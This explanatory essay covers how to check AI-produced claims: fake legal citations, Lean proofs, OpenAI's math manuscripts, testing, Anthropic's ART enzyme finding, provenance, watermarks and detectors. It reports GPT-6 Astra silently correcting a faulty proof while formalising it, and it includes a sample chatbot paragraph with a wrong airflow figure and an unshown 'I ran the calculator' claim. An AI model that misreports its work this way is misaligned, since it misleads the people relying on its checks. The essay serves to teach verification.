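Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, typically fake citations. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The count was 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October it was 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to a blog post by the company Vaquill. That is about three new cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since.

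*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It misses invented cases that nobody noticed, and it can't show how often filings written with AI contain invented cases, because nobody counts the filings without them.

The third step matters because a source can exist, support the claim and still be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as "confirmed" by an advisory group of mathematicians. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. The group had said the papers included solutions to "hundreds" of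 open questions, which may be why Engadget used the word "confirmed".

If a chatbot wrote that independent mathematicians had confirmed the results and cited Engadget, its citation would pass the first two steps. A reader would have to check the group's own statement to catch the problem. Finding the same sentence on five other news sites would not help if they had all copied it from Engadget.

### Formal proofs

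A reader can check a mathematical claim without trusting whoever made it, by checking the proof. This takes experts a long time, and they sometimes miss mistakes. A proof assistant such as Lean can do part of this checking. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel rejects any step the rules don't permit, even one that a human referee might accept because it looks obvious.

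A user can get Lean to accept an incomplete proof by using the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or by adding axioms, including false ones. Both are easy to search for.

Checking that the formal theorem means what the prose claims is harder. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. A translator who forgets this can produce a theorem that Lean correctly verifies but that isn't the one in the paper. A theorem about all numbers with some property is also trivially true if, because of a mistake in the definition, no number has that property. The kernel can't detect either mistake because it has no access to what the mathematician meant.

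The formal proof can also differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example using p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem, which is true, is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The paper's deliberately faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

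The same researchers found mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that they do not, and published a paper together with a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper takes a function F and constructs another, N⁻¹F, from it. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest size reached by a function G or any of its derivatives up to order m. The paper and the Lean code then give different bounds:

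paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of F. For another estimate, on pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean proof, provided experts have checked its final statement, but a mathematician still has to check the printed lemma before using it.

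The researchers also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, so no program can translate every such text faithfully. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the researchers did.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions in late November.

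Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

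Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If outsiders found it within a day, OpenAI's checks before publication missed an error that experts could find quickly, which affects how far readers can trust the remaining manuscripts.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but they reflect only problems found in the first days, so 2% is not an error rate. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without Lean versions.

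Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The most useful figure for judging the unchecked proofs would be how often the model's proofs turned out to be wrong. If 900 of 1,000 proofs that it presented as complete were correct, an unchecked proof would deserve much more confidence than if only 400 were. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the number of published results, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

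Outsiders cannot make any of these checks while a proof is secret. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe fundamental forces, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the proof has 1,147 pages and that a committee of five physicists is withholding it until its members are convinced that it is correct.

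### Programs

People usually check a program by running it on inputs for which they know the right output. A failed test shows that the program or the test is wrong, but a passed test shows only that the program gave the expected output for that input. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and even 2000, but the wrong one for 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

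Testers can rarely try every input a program might receive. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Testers therefore choose inputs where mistakes are likely, such as zero, an empty list or the largest number allowed.

In 2006, Joshua Bloch, a programmer who worked on the Java language, described an error in Java's standard search routine that had gone unnoticed for about nine years. To find the middle of a sorted list, the routine added the positions of the two ends and halved the sum. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could exceed the largest number the routine could store and come out negative. Few people had lists that long when Bloch wrote the routine, so it passed ordinary tests. He had based it on a textbook version that had been proved correct,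 but the proof applied to whole numbers with no size limit, unlike the ones the computer used.

When a model writes both a program and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. If the model wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year in both, the program will pass. Tests are a better check when someone else writes them from the requirements, before seeing the program, and keeps some of them from the model.

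### Experiments

Scientists have to find out what an enzyme does by experiment, because no proof can establish it. The experiment is most convincing if they state their prediction beforehand. Someone who sees the result first can nearly always find an explanation that fits it.

The larger a search is, the more patterns it will find that occur only by chance. If a striking pattern occurs by chance next to one gene in 10,000, a search through 200,000 genes will find about 20 meaningless examples. An AI system can search that many genes overnight and write a plausible explanation for each example. Researchers can test whether a pattern is real by stating it exactly and then looking for it in data that wasn't used in the search.

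Replication means other people repeat the work, ideally with their own materials and equipment. It can expose a contaminated sample, a faulty instrument or a result the first team got by luck. It is less informative if the second team reuses the first team's data.

Anthropic announced a discovery of this kind on 23 September 2026. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed short repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the gene for one of these enzymes and the gene for an unknown protein.

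The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Anthropic's human researchers ran the laboratory experiments on the new system, which the company called ART. The results suggest that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR, but nobody yet knows what it does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biochemist Aaron Engelhart calls the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and points out that they do not demonstrate gene editing. A good next test would be to predict which DNA or RNA ART acts on, change the repeated sequences, and see whether its target changes as predicted.

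Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not yet published their findings, but they had regularly used Claude and shared key results with it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that no evidence has established that the company used Mestre's work.

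The claim that ART exists and has the features Anthropic describes is separate from the claim that Claude discovered it. Mestre's account supports the first claim, because he calls the two findings essentially the same, and a pattern that two groups have found is less likely to be a mistake. But according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says his group analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic's agents found. If that experiment went wrong, it could have misled both groups. And if Claude did learn of the system from Mestre's drafts, its agreement with him would add even less support.

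The second claim needs different evidence, because no laboratory test of ART can show how Claude came to notice it. Investigators would need the exact prompts, the agents' logs and a search of the training data for Mestre's drafts. They could also repeat the search for ART with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything. If that model found ART, the drafts were not necessary. If it didn't, the result would be unclear, since an older model might be worse at the task.

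"Discovered" is also ambiguous, because Claude could have found the system without help even though Mestre had found it first. A similar confusion arose in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a news report reproduced on SoylentNews, the solutions were already in the literature, and "open" on the site that listed the problems meant only that its owner did not know of a solution. The solutions were genuine, but GPT-5 had found them in existing papers rather than working them out itself.

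OpenAI says that nearly every one of its manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent. Lean can confirm a theorem, but not how a manuscript was produced. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat OpenAI's claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

### Recordings

People can rarely repeat the event that a recording shows, so they have to examine the file. Even people who look or listen carefully do little better than guessing when they judge whether a recording is genuine. They can instead check for a signed provenance record, search for a watermark or run a detector.

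C2PA is an open standard for provenance records, named after the group of companies and organisations that develops it. A camera that supports it calculates a hash of each picture, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the picture. The camera then uses a secret key to sign the hash and details such as the time and the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Editing software can add its own signed entries listing the changes.

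A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. The scene may still be staged, and a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. Camera makers can make mistakes too. In 2025 a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6III could be used to sign a picture that did not qualify. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates.

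A missing provenance record proves very little, because many cameras don't create one, screenshots don't preserve it, and websites often remove it from uploaded files. *The Washington Post* tested this in October 2025 by posting an AI-generated video with a provenance record on eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would see it.

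A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when someone copies the file without its record. Google's SynthID changes an image slightly, in ways that people can't see but a matching program can detect. For text, a secret key gives each possible next token a score, and the model more often picks high-scoring tokens from among those that suit the sentence. In a simplified version, every token scores 0 or 1, and ordinary text averages 0.5 while marked text averages 0.6. That difference could easily be chance over 25 tokens, but over 1,000 tokens it is more than six standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce.

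Dathathri and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and that users rated watermarked and unwatermarked text about equally. The method works poorly on short answers and on questions with only one good answer, because the model has little choice of words. Thorough rewriting or translation can also weaken the watermark.

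A watermark shows that a tool that adds that mark made or altered the content, but it does not show that the content is false. A chatbot's correct answer may carry a watermark, and so may a real photograph after someone has used an AI tool to remove a speck of dust.

Not finding a generator's mark in an image is weaker evidence than finding one, because many generators add no mark or a different one. Suppose 100 of 200 disputed images are fake, and the checker finds a mark in 40 of the fakes and none of the real images. Of the 160 images with no detected mark, 100 are real. An image in that group therefore has about a 63% chance of being real, compared with 50% before the check.

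Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, so they need no cooperation from the people who made the file. Their error rates depend heavily on the material. Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard performance measure, openly available detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Generators have improved since then, so these figures may not hold for fakes made in late 2026.

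Detectors of AI-written text have also done badly. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

Even a much better detector gives many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos, and that 20 of every 1,000 videos on a site are fake. It will flag 18 fakes and 49 real videos, so only 27% of flagged videos are fake. If the detector flags a video that already had a 50% chance of being fake, that chance rises to about 95%. A detector is therefore more useful for checking a video that is already suspicious than for proving that one found in a routine scan is fake.

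### Checking one paragraph

Most AI-written text mixes several kinds of claim. Suppose that a school plans to buy an air cleaner for each of its 20 classrooms, at £300 each, and a chatbot has written this advice:

> Air cleaners cut pupils' sick days by 30%, according to a 2024 trial in twelve schools. One unit supplies 300 cubic metres of clean air an hour, which gives a 200-cubic-metre classroom your target of six air changes an hour. It produces no ozone, so it is safe for pupils with asthma. I ran the supplier's calculator, and electricity will cost £18 a year per room. The maker's video shows the unit clearing a smoke-filled room in five minutes.

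The sentences have to be split, because some contain more than one claim. The first asserts that the trial took place, that sick days fell by 30%, and that the air cleaners caused the fall. The claim about asthma depends on the one about ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs and that some air cleaners produce. The school can then rank the claims by what a mistake would cost:

| Claim | If it is wrong | Test |
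|---|---|---|
| The unit produces no ozone | A pupil could have an asthma attack | An independent laboratory's certificate for this exact model |
| One unit gives six air changes an hour | The classrooms get too little clean air | Divide 300 by 200 |
| A trial found 30% fewer sick days | The school may spend £6,000 for little benefit | Find the trial and read it, then look for others |
| Electricity costs £18 a year per room | The budget is slightly out | Multiply power, hours and price |
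| The video shows smoke clearing in five minutes | Very little | None needed |

The school could start with the division, which takes a few seconds. One unit gives 1.5 air changes an hour, not six, so each room would need four units and the purchase would cost £24,000 instead of £6,000.

The higher price makes the trial more important. Finding it in a journal would confirm that it exists, and reading it would show whether sick days fell by 30%. To judge whether the air cleaners caused the fall, the school should check that the researchers assigned schools to the two groups at random and named sick days as the outcome before the trial began. With only twelve schools, one bad winter cold could distort the result, so a second trial elsewhere would add a lot of evidence.

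The school should also check the certificate by looking up the model number on the laboratory's own list, because a maker can display a certificate for a different model. A pass would rule out dangerous levels of ozone under the test conditions, but it wouldn't show that the unit is safe for every pupil with asthma. A parent or doctor may know of other triggers.

The label gives the unit's power as 50 watts. Over 1,330 school hours it would use 66.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs £17.96 at 27 pence per kilowatt-hour. That figure is right for one unit whether or not the chatbot ran the calculator, so the school doesn't need to see a log. Four units would cost about £72 per room.

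The school's decision doesn't depend on the video, so the school can ignore it. Even a signed, unaltered recording would not show how large the room was or whether someone had opened a window behind the camera.
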